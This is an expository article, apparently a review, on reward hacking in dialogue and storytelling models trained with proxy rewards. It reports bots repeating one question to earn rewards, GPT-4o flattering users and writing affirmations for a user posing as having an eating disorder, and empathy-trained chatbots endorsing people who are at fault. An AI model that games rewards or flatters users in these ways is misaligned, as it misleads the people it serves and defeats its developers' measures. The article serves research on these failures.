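A sample conversation suggests why. A bot trained with the KL penalty answered a greeting by wishing the user a great day, and the user replied that this was "very sweet of you". The bot then said it was excited, and excited to meet new people. Most people give thanks for a kind wish out of politeness, and the sentiment classifier scores those thanks as positive. A user who gets one kind wish after another will probably stay polite but find the conversation dull.

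Users could also vote individual replies up or down with a button. In both years they voted more favorably on the reference model's replies than on those of any bot in the table. Users' deliberate votes agreed with their ratings, but their spontaneous reactions did not.

These measures had looked promising before anyone used them as rewards. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) combined measures of sentiment, laughter, similarity, questions and message length into a single score. They fitted its weights to human ratings of some bots and used it to predict the ratings of others. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.7 across twelve bots, none of which had been trained to raise the score. The study independently supports the reference model's high rating, since a bot of the same design,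 trained on the same Reddit conversations, got 18.16 from different raters.

This case seems to fit Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because the measures correlated with quality among ordinary bots but training on them lowered quality. But the training method may be partly responsible. Jaques and colleagues suspect that with so little data, the bots narrowed their replies to the few kinds of recorded conversation that had earned high rewards. This would explain why diversity fell so much, and why even a bot trained on users' votes, a fairly direct sign of approval, got a lower rating than the reference model (14.53 against 16.03). That bot also did not receive more votes than the others. The researchers say that users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

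### Which reward worked best

Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate bot on each reward in 2019, always with the KL penalty and Ψ-learning.

| Reward | Total rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 15.40 | 13.91–16.89 |
| Questions | 14.71 | 13.08–16.34 |
| Words typed | 13.70 | 12.26–15.14 |
| Improving mood | 13.60 | 11.97–15.23 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | 11.73–15.41 |
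| Users' votes | 13.00 | 11.35–14.65 |
| Laughter | 12.98 | 11.38–14.58 |
| Semantic similarity | 12.43 | 10.68–14.18 |

Every range overlaps with every other, but this does not rule out a real difference. Treating the ratings as independent gives a gap of 2.97 ± 2.30 points between sentiment and similarity, which would usually count as significant. But these are the highest and lowest of eight results, and picking the extremes exaggerates the gap. The order of the bots in between means very little. All eight are well below the reference model's 18.59.

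The advantage of sentiment over votes disappeared in 2020, when the bots trained on them scored 14.40 and 14.53. The 2020 scores gave more support to the earlier result for similarity. The bot trained on similarity between sentence vectors scored 12.85, the second-lowest of the eight, while one trained on simple word overlap scored 14.60. The similarity reward was meant to keep the bot on topic, but people rated its replies as less related to what they had said than the reference model's, at 2.11 against 3.02 in 2019 and 2.03 against 2.43 in 2020.

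For the 2020 study, the group chose its rewards more carefully. It computed 30 candidate measures and checked which were higher for replies that users had upvoted. Conversation length was not higher for those replies, so the group dropped it.

Their formula for conversation length had another weakness. In a conversation of N turns, turn n received γ^(N−n) · N points. With γ = 0.5, the discount they used in training, the ninth turn of a ten-turn conversation gets 5 points, the eighth gets 2.5 and the first gets about 0.02. The reply just before the end therefore gets the most points, even if it is the reason the user left. It may well be the reason, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that many people left after expressing negative feelings.

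The 2020 study added two penalties for repeated words, one within a reply and one across the conversation. A bot trained only on these penalties got the best rating of any trained bot, 15.48. The reference model got 16.03, but the difference could be due to chance. The result also fits the researchers' explanation that repetition was the main problem with the other trained bots.

The combined reward included both penalties and six other measures that had passed the check against votes. The bot trained on it with the same method scored 11.30, lower than any of the eight bots trained on a single reward. Each rater tried only seven or eight of the bots, so different people may have rated the two groups, but the gap of more than four points to the best single-reward bot is too large to dismiss. A measure that agrees with users' votes by itself can evidently still do harm as part of a sum. The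 researchers set the weights by chatting with the bots and tried only three sets of weights.

### The same question reward at two levels

Some of the same researchers then returned to simulated conversations and policy gradients in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). A bot talked to a fixed copy of itself for seven turns in total, because longer conversations tended to drift off topic. No users took part in training, so the rewards could not include laughter or other human reactions.

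The bot earned rewards for positive sentiment, for asking a question and for replies similar to the other speaker's message. It lost points for repeating words from its earlier turns and for toxic language. A classifier trained on 160,000 labelled online comments measured toxicity.

Saleh and colleagues wanted to know whether rewards work better when they act on whole replies. Their network composes a reply in two steps. It draws a vector z of 600 numbers that represents the reply as a whole, then writes the words one at a time with z as a guide. Word-level training changes only the probabilities of the words. Utterance-level training also changes the probabilities from which the network draws z:

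change in θ ∝ R · [a · ∇ log p(z|s) + b · ∇ log π(y|z,s)]

Here R is the total discounted reward for the reply and later turns, s is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and a and b are weights. Setting a = 0 would give word-level training. The reasoning is that a fault such as repeating an earlier question belongs to the whole reply and is hard to attribute to particular words.

Crowdworkers chatted with a bot for each reward and each kind of training. They gave four ratings from 1 to 7. The totals above also include a rating for empathy, so they are not comparable with these.

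| Reward | Total, word-level training | Total, utterance-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 |
| Low toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 |
| Non-repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 |
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 |

The published totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of the four ratings. For the question reward, the ratings add up to 11.23 and 15.48. The gap between the two bots is about 4.3 points whether it is calculated from the published totals or the sums. Saleh and colleagues give no error ranges, but in the earlier tests a gap of this size would have been well beyond chance.

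The same reward thus produced both the worst and the best bot in the table. The bot with word-level training quickly learned to repeat one question. It collected more of the question reward than the bot with utterance-level training, but people rated it much lower. Its diversity rating was 2.45, compared with 4.47.

The same pattern appeared with the similarity reward, which was meant to make the bot's replies depend more on what users had said. Utterance-level training raised the similarity score more than word-level training did, but users rated the resulting bot lower on this quality, at 2.22 compared with 2.73. The 2.22 rating was the lowest of all ten bots.

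These results are also evidence against treating conversation length as a sign of enjoyment. Users chatted longest with the bot that kept repeating its question. Its score on Saleh and colleagues' measure of length was 12.98, compared with 10.66 to 12.36 for the other nine bots. Users may have stayed because a question invites an answer, or because they were trying to get the bot to say something else.

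Pushing a chatbot towards question words can produce bad replies even without reinforcement learning. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues raised the probability of question words and question marks while a chatbot was generating its replies. When they raised it enough, the chatbot wrote replies such as "What???????" and "Who? When? How?" They got better results by training a model to ask questions in a chosen share of its turns, such as 20% or 70%, and letting it decide when.

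A target rate also avoids a basic flaw in the question reward, which is highest when every turn contains a question. See and colleagues point out that asking too few questions can seem self-centred and asking too many can seem nosy, so the ideal rate is somewhere in between. Utterance-level training may have done well partly because the resulting model did not ask a question in every turn.

The toxicity penalty did better at its narrower task. Saleh and colleagues had the bots answer 10,000 messages and counted swear words. The reference model swore in 1.5% of its replies, and the bots rewarded for low toxicity swore less than a third as often. But they were not necessarily better at conversation. When a user called one of them an idiot, for example, it gave the irrelevant reply that it was in its sunroom a lot.

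### Are conflicting rewards harder to exploit?

Saleh and colleagues argue that a combination of rewards that sometimes conflict is difficult to exploit. For example, a bot that repeats one question gains on the question reward but loses on the non-repetition reward. They trained bots on all five rewards together, weighting non-repetition at 0.5, questions at 0.25, sentiment at 0.15, and similarity and toxicity at 0.05 each.

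| Bot | Total rating |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 14.27 |
| All five rewards, word-level training | 13.84 |
| All five rewards, utterance-level training | 14.49 |

The gain from utterance-level training, 0.22 points on a scale from 4 to 28, is too small to support Saleh and colleagues' claim that it improved conversation quality. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' tests, a reference model of this kind scored a total of 14.42 on the same four ratings, so repeating the test with new people can shift the total by almost as much as this gain. Users also found the trained bot slightly less diverse than the reference model. The result is better evidence that the bot could become more positive and less toxic without losing quality, which is useful for a product and more than the 2019 and 2020 bots achieved.

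The best support for the argument comes from word-level training, where the bot trained on the question reward alone had a diversity rating of 2.45 and the one trained on all five rewards had 3.67. Adding the other rewards apparently stopped the repeated question, but it is less clear that conflict between the rewards was the reason. The question reward had only a quarter of the total weight in the combination, and weakening it might have had the same effect. Saleh and colleagues did not test a weaker question reward by itself.

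Combining rewards also did not make the bot better than a good single reward. With utterance-level training, the bot rewarded only for questions scored higher than the combined-reward bot on all four ratings, including 3.27 against 2.91 for quality. This comparison is rough because the two bots were in separate studies.

The earlier experiments are also discouraging. The 2019 bot that asked a question at every turn was also trained on a combined reward, but that reward included no penalty for repetition. The 2020 reward did include one, yet without a KL penalty the bot's diversity rating was 1.15 out of 7, close to the minimum. The bots in that study repeated themselves more than the reference model, so they also did worse on the repetition score. The result is therefore not quite a case of exploitation, but it does show that adding a conflicting reward doesn't help if training fails to optimise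 it.

Whether two rewards conflict depends on their exact rules. Saleh and colleagues' repetition penalty ignores question words and common function words such as "are" and "you". A bot that asked "How are you?" at every turn would therefore get the full question reward with no repetition penalty, while one that kept asking "What music do you like?" would lose points for repeating "music". No bot in the study is known to have asked "How are you?" at every turn, but the two largest rewards would not have discouraged it.

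Later work has tried to stop a high score on one reward from making up for a low score on another. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that sets a threshold for each part of a combined reward and adjusts the weights during training to enforce it. A bot could then not offset heavy repetition by asking more questions. But the bot that keeps asking "How are you?" would still meet the threshold for repetition, so its developers would have to rewrite the repetition rule.

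## User approval and simulated emotion as rewards for large language models

Jaques and colleagues had too few user votes to train on effectively, but by 2025 OpenAI had enough. According to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using its chatbot ChatGPT, and they could mark replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, the company added a reward based on these votes to the training of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had begun to flatter users.

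### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest explanation. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In this case it included validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores each response with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

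A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights add up to 1, and the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on user approval score them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of the approval signals | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If a developer tests two approval signals one at a time, each with a weight of 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher than the flattering one, but the flattering reply scores higher when both signals are used together. The numbers in this example are invented, and it covers only part of OpenAI's explanation, which also includes memory and fresher data, neither of which is a reward signal.

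A vote records whether a user liked a reply at that moment. OpenAI still says votes are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may like a reply because it is right or because it agrees with them. They also tend to vote before acting on the advice, so a vote can't show whether the advice was good. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

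The tests before release did not reveal the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure votes, along with usage and side-by-side preferences. Training had just rewarded the model for getting votes, so a good result on that measure was weak evidence of better replies.

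Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

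The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some users. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems even when the A/B results are good. It kept using user feedback, but said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that users soon tire of, but it makes training harder, because satisfaction over several weeks is difficult to trace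 to particular replies.

### What outsiders could check

MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* notes that users found GPT-4o agreeing with them on all kinds of topics where some pushback would have been normal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

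The cause is less certain. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the weights of the reward signals or compares versions of the model trained with and without the new signal, and outsiders cannot repeat the training. MacStories pointed to a change in the system prompt, which is unrelated to rewards, as a possible cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that the changes "may have played a part".

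The two posts also differ on how new the votes were. In the first, OpenAI says it already used votes to shape its models, while in the second it describes an additional reward signal based on them. Both can be true, but then the problem would be how the update used or weighted the votes, rather than the use of votes at all. On 30 April, the software developer Simon Willison called the first post "relatively thin" (Willison, 2025), and two days later he welcomed the second as much more detailed. Even the second post is a company's account of its own mistake, and it is better evidence of OpenAI's decisions than of the votes' effect on the model.

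### Rewarding a simulated person's mood

Researchers without millions of users can have a language model play the user. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this to train a chatbot that comforts people. After each of the chatbot's replies, the simulated user reports a mood from 0 to 100, and the mood at the end of the conversation becomes the reward.

The simulator is DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, instructed to play a character. Each character has a personality, a background story, a purpose for the conversation and a hidden goal, such as getting useful advice or being listened to. The background story specifies which kinds of reply should raise or lower the character's mood.

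When the chatbot replies, the simulator first writes down what the reply is trying to express and whether it suits the hidden goal. It then describes the character's thoughts and feelings, and finally gives a change in mood between −10 and 10. A program adds this number to the current mood, and the simulator writes the character's next message in a tone to match. At 100 the character says thank you and goodbye. The conversation also ends if the mood falls too low or the turns run out. If e is the final mood, the reward is

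r = e / 100

For example, if the mood starts at 50 and changes by +8, −3 and +10, it ends at 65 and the chatbot receives 0.65. The chatbot receives the same reward whether good advice or false reassurance made the character happy.

Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable, a term from training models on mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution. People can read the simulator's reasoning and see how it arrived at a number, but how a fictional character feels has no known solution. The simulator is in effect an LLM judge that estimates a character's mood instead of giving a grade.

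They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. In the versions marked "with planning", the model writes out its thoughts before each reply.

| Model | Average final mood | Ended at 100 | Ended below 10 | Mood in everyday chat | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 |
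| PPO with planning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 |
| GRPO with planning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 |

The best result, 79.2, came close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. But the test uses the same simulator as the reward, run by the same language model, and its 100 characters have the same eight hidden goals as the 500 in training. The test characters are new, so the result shows that the chatbot learned more than how to please the 500 it trained with. Wang and colleagues report no ratings from real people who talked to the chatbot, so the paper doesn't show that talking to it would make people feel better.

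They cite earlier work in which the simulator's mood scores correlated with established psychological measures. This correlation, like the one Ghandeharioun and colleagues found, may not hold for a chatbot trained to raise the score.

The gains were also smaller when test conditions differed from training. In everyday chat, the best model improved by 24 points, compared with 66 in conversations about personal troubles. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator, whose characters revealed less about themselves and responded well only if a reply served their hidden goal. The best model scored 59.6 with these characters, compared with 79.2 with the ordinary ones. The ordinary characters sometimes cheered up at general encouragement that didn't serve their goal, which may explain part of the higher score.

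Making the simulator stricter during training did not help. A chatbot with planning that trained on the stricter characters scored 44.7 with them, lower than the one trained on the easier characters. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved characters give a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

Wang and colleagues argue that their reward resists reward hacking. The characters want different things, so no single trick should please them all, and the chatbot did not improve just by writing longer replies. It also became better at choosing when to give advice, though it rarely gave any. However, the evidence on length rules out only one shortcut. Praise became much more frequent during training, which they take as a sign of genuine empathy. But 57 of the 500 training characters had the hidden goal of being praised, and another 66 wanted to hear that they were not at fault. With those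 characters, praise and agreement raise the reward whether or not the character deserves them.

*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a similar chatbot whose reward is the sum of an empathy score and a score for sounding human. The second score may discourage stock phrases, but neither measures whether a reply is true.

### Agreement for everyone

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a chatbot learns from characters who want validation. They trained the same Qwen model in RLVER's environment, with a newer language model as the simulator, and varied only the share of these characters, from 0% to 50%. They put the share in RLVER's own mix at 24.6%, which matches the combined share of characters who want to hear that they are not at fault and characters who want praise.

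They then gave the chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half the posters to be at fault. Two language models checked whether each reply endorsed the poster, meaning it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault. Two human annotators labelled a sample of 150 replies, and where they agreed, the models' labels matched theirs at least 96% of the time.

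Before training, the chatbot endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seeking characters, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of these characters raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 points as measured by one judging model and 4.4 points as measured by the other.

Asking for honesty made little difference. Some versions of the posts ended by asking to be told directly if the poster was wrong. Across the six training runs with 24.6% or 50% validation seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by an average of 11 points with this request and 13 points without it.

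A chatbot might endorse more at-fault posters because it can no longer tell who is at fault, or because it has become readier to endorse anyone. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters it endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means that the chatbot separates the two groups better, and a lower c means that it endorses more readily. Before training, H was 61% and F was 34%, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. Suppose F then rises to 47%. If the chatbot separates the groups as well as before, H has to rise to about 73%, and c falls to about −0.27.

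The results were close to this. With RLVER's mix of characters, H rose to between 67% and 78%. Raising the share of validation seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 or 0.69, depending on the judging model, while d′ did not fall. The chatbot still treated people at fault differently from people who were not, but it endorsed both more often.

The likely reason is that the chatbot usually could not tell what a character wanted. The opening message predicted the character's hidden goal only slightly better than chance, so training favoured the replies that earned the highest reward on average. Suppose one character in four seeks validation, and a validating reply scores 0.20 higher than a candid one with those characters and 0.02 lower with the rest. Validation then scores 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.035 higher on average, even though three quarters of the characters prefer a candid reply.

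When Zhang and colleagues stated each character's goal during training, the chatbot learned to endorse those seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and to endorse others less often than before training. Stating goals does not solve the problem, because few real users say they want validation, and those who do may still be wrong.

Replacing the mood score did not remove the effect either. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate whole conversations from 1 to 10 without seeing the character's goal or mood score. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, training with 50% validation seekers raised endorsement by 13 points over training with none, compared with 17 points under the mood reward. The rating model could read the characters' reactions, so the characters' wish for validation could probably still influence the reward. Zhang and colleagues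 also tried penalizing endorsement, but the results varied between training runs.

Existing tests of sycophancy and emotional intelligence barely detected the change, so a developer who relied on them would have seen no problem. One of these tests counts a warm reply as validating even if it also tells the poster what they did wrong.

Five of the six usable chatbots that other teams had trained for empathy and released also gave more endorsement than their original models did to at-fault posters who asked for honesty. For RLVER's GRPO version, the increase was 3 to 6 points. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment because the chatbots also differ from their original models in other ways, and a prediction made in advance about two of them held for only one. The controlled experiment is also limited, because it used simulated users in training and mostly one small model.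 Earlier, *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how such chatbots hold up in adversarial conversations, but it did not examine their endorsement of people at fault.

### Warmth and factual errors

RLVER's maths scores barely changed, but maths problems are a poor test of whether training a chatbot to comfort people makes it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that warmer models made more factual errors even though they did as well as before on standard tests.

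The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes training five language models to imitate 3,667 replies from real conversations with chatbots, each rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. This training used no reward, so the experiment concerns warmth itself rather than the use of mood scores as a reward.

The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, while the summary of the published version gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was 11 points when they mentioned a false belief of their own. People who come to a chatbot for comfort are often sad and sometimes mistaken, so these conditions matter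 most for a system like RLVER.

A control experiment supports warmth as the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the changes in the models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

It is less clear whether developers can avoid this harm. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) ask whether it is inherent in training for empathy or results from how researchers build the training data. If the data is the cause, developers could keep the warmth without the harm. They also report that warmth training makes models easier to trick into producing harmful output, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear change in how often their models refused harmful requests.

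*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a hand-written correction, a penalty for replies that mirror the user's emotions too closely:

R = R_helpful − 0.1 · max(0, similarity − 0.3)

The similarity is the cosine between the emotional content of the user's message and that of the reply. The penalty almost reverses the 2019 reward that gave chatbots points for resembling the user. A similarity of 0.8 lowers the reward by 0.05 points and a perfect match lowers it by 0.07, so the penalty matters only if other differences in reward are small. It also misses calm flattery, because a soothing reply that tells an angry user he did nothing wrong may have a low similarity to his message and receive no penalty. The paper presents its two constants as a theoretical starting point, not as an experimental result.

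This research has largely not tested dependence on chatbots. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the concerns raised by the GPT-4o update, but Ibrahim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested individual answers. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to measure dependence.

### Rewarding what a reply leads to

A developer can also reward a chatbot for what the user gets done. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) aims to train an assistant to find out what a user needs before doing the work. Scoring each reply by itself discourages clarifying questions, because they don't immediately solve the user's problem.

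They scored a reply by simulating what could follow it. A language model played a user with a goal, and the program continued the conversation several times from the same reply, usually for up to two more turns. The reward was the average over these continuations of

task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task success term compares the final result with a reference, for example by checking whether the code works. The middle term penalises long conversations, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and λ sets how severe the penalty is. An LLM judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

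In one case, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gave code that also removed common words, which the user had not asked for. Another first asked about the user's preferences. An LLM judge rated the immediate code as more helpful, although it was wrong. The question did better in simulated continuations of the conversation, because the answer to it led to correct code.

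Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model under instructions to ask clarifying questions. These are the results for the version that learned to prefer the better-scoring of two replies while generating new conversations:

| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's word overlap with the original (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
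| Code that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The largest gain, in interactivity as scored by an LLM judge, is the least convincing because that score was also part of the reward. The improvement in how often code passes its tests is small but is better evidence.

Wu and colleagues also tested the assistant with 201 crowdworkers. Each spent at least eight turns writing a blog post, personal statement or creative piece with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished in 10.4% less time. CollabLLM users gave their document a score of 9 or 10 in 56.9% of cases, compared with 39.3% for users of the untrained model.

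These ratings are a form of user approval, like the votes on ChatGPT, but CollabLLM was not trained on them, so they are a better test. The time saving is also useful evidence, because an assistant can't shorten the work by flattery alone. The quality of the documents is less certain, since only the writers themselves rated it.

The comments suggest that asking more questions was not enough by itself. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said the model told to ask questions kept repeating the same ones, and people took longest with that model. CollabLLM did better, but it also sometimes asked for information users had already given.

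CollabLLM also asked too many questions on other tasks. In a test with questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. Apparently, either the token penalty was too weak to prevent these unnecessary questions or the training tasks included too few clear requests.

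The method also needs a reference to compare each result with. That works for code and maths. For documents, Wu and colleagues used existing online articles as references, so a good article that took a different approach would score poorly. A conversation about a user's quarrel with a friend has no reference solution, so a developer who used this method for such conversations would have to rely on a judge's opinion or the user's mood.

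## Visual storytelling: word-overlap scores and three criteria put in their place

In visual storytelling, a program writes a short story for a sequence of photographs, usually five photographs with one sentence each. Comparing a text with a reference works even less well for these stories than for articles, because two people looking at the same photographs will tell different stories. Most of this research uses the dataset from *Visual Storytelling* (Huang, Ferraro and colleagues, 2016), which contains 10,117 Flickr albums of birthdays, graduations and similar events. Paid crowdworkers wrote five stories for each album.

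In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) show how much these stories can differ. For the same pictures of two children, one writer described a brother and sister excited about their first day of school, and another described siblings making up after refusing to talk. A program's story that told either version well would share few words with the other.

### Three ways to count shared words

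BLEU measures the fraction of a generated text's words and short phrases that also occur in a reference. The usual version computes this fraction for sequences of one, two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean, so the score is zero if no four-word sequence matches. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. *CIDEr* (2014) gives the example of "The The The", which gets credit for one "The" if no reference uses the word twice. BLEU also penalizes very short texts.

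METEOR also counts other forms of a word and words with similar meanings as matches. It gives more weight to recall, the share of the reference's words matched in the text, than to precision, the share of the text's words matched in the reference. Matches in unbroken runs score higher than scattered ones.

CIDEr gives rarer phrases more weight. A phrase found in the references for 10 out of 10,000 images has a weight proportional to log 1,000, while a phrase found in the references for all 10,000 has a weight of log 1, which is zero. The score is the average cosine similarity between the weighted phrase counts of the text and those of each reference.

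All three can give a sensible story a low score. One of Wang and colleagues' generated stories begins "I had a great time at the restaurant today. The food was delicious." The reference begins "The table of food was a pleasure to see!" Both stories are about enjoying a meal, but the only two-word sequences they share are "food was" and "of food". They share no three-word sequence, so the generated story scores zero on BLEU-3, which compares sequences of up to three words. *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After* (2019) also found many sensible stories among those that scored zero on BLEU-4 and CIDEr.

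METEOR became the standard score for visual storytelling because Huang and colleagues found that it agreed best with human judgment. They asked raters how much they would like to use such a story to share their own photos with friends. The correlation with these ratings was 0.22 for METEOR and 0.08 for BLEU, so METEOR accounted for about 5% of the variation. People had written all 3,000 stories in the test, so it did not show how METEOR scores nonsense.

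The same paper gives an early warning that a higher METEOR score doesn't guarantee a sensible story. Huang and colleagues stopped their generator from using any content word twice in a story, which raised METEOR by 2.3 points. In their sample, however, the rule replaced a repetitive ending about a dog in the water with a nonsensical one, "The boat was a little too much to drink."

### Training on METEOR

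Wang and colleagues tested these scores as rewards. Their policy was a recurrent network that wrote a sentence for each photo. They first trained it to predict the next word of human stories, then trained it further with a policy gradient, using a different score as the reward in each run. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
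| None | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

The text that scored 40.2 on METEOR, the field's main measure, was gibberish, although the score would have looked like a breakthrough next to the best earlier system's 34.1. One sample story begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and ends "The, and it were to be the." Training on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, produced the string "we the was a . and to the ." five times.

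With METEOR as the reward, BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, rose along with the METEOR score, but BLEU-4 halved and CIDEr fell almost to zero. The model had apparently learned to produce words such as "the", "to" and "were", which occur in nearly every reference. METEOR gives credit for matching these words, but CIDEr gives them almost no weight.

Training on BLEU or CIDEr lowered the scores much less, probably because the model learned little from either reward. Wang and colleagues found that a large share of stories scored close to zero on both measures. If every story the model generates for an album scores zero, the policy-gradient update is also zero.

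### A reward learned from human stories

Wang and colleagues' reward model learns to score human text above the policy's, like the discriminator that Li and colleagues had used for dialogue a year earlier. It scores each sentence together with its photograph, and training alternates between the reward model and the policy. If the policy learns to earn high scores with poor text, the next round of reward training can lower those scores, which a fixed formula such as METEOR can't do.

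For a story W, the policy is trained to increase

R(W) − log π(W)

where R is the learned reward and π(W) is the probability that the policy gives to the story. The second term favours stories that the policy currently considers improbable, so it encourages variety. The best policy for a fixed R is proportional to exp(R). This is the formula for the KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that considers all texts equally likely. The reward model therefore has to penalise ungrammatical text by itself.

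In a test with 150 photo sequences, five workers each saw a human story and a machine story and had to pick the human one.

| Reward | METEOR | Workers who picked the machine's story | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| BLEU | 34.6 | 23.4% | 8.7% |
| CIDEr | 34.9 | 13.8% | 5.9% |
| Learned | 35.0 | 38.4% | 7.4% |

The four systems' METEOR scores are within half a point of one another, but the share of workers deceived by their stories ranges from 14% to 38%. Training on CIDEr hardly changed any of the automatic scores but made the stories easier to recognise as machine-written. Wang and colleagues say that the stories produced with the learned reward fooled nearly half of the workers, but that figure includes workers who were unsure.

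In direct comparisons, workers also preferred the stories from the learned reward to those from the model without a reward. The margin was 62% to 25% for relevance to the photos, 66% to 19% for expressiveness and 64% to 20% for concreteness.

This reward also has a flaw. It scores each sentence separately, so a sentence that fits its photo can get the highest score even if it contradicts or repeats the one before. A later paper includes a story from this system in which military officers appear in the first sentence and "the president of the company" gives a speech in the fourth.

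### Relevance, coherence and expressiveness as formulas

*What Makes A Good Story?* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), published at a conference in 2020, returned to hand-written rewards. It names three qualities of a good photo story and gives a formula for each. The program computes all three for every sentence.

Relevance is a version of BLEU that uses only single words and two-word phrases and gives extra weight to the things in the picture. The program lists the objects and people that the human writers mentioned for a photo. A phrase that names some of them has the weight

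1 + β · Σ F(o)

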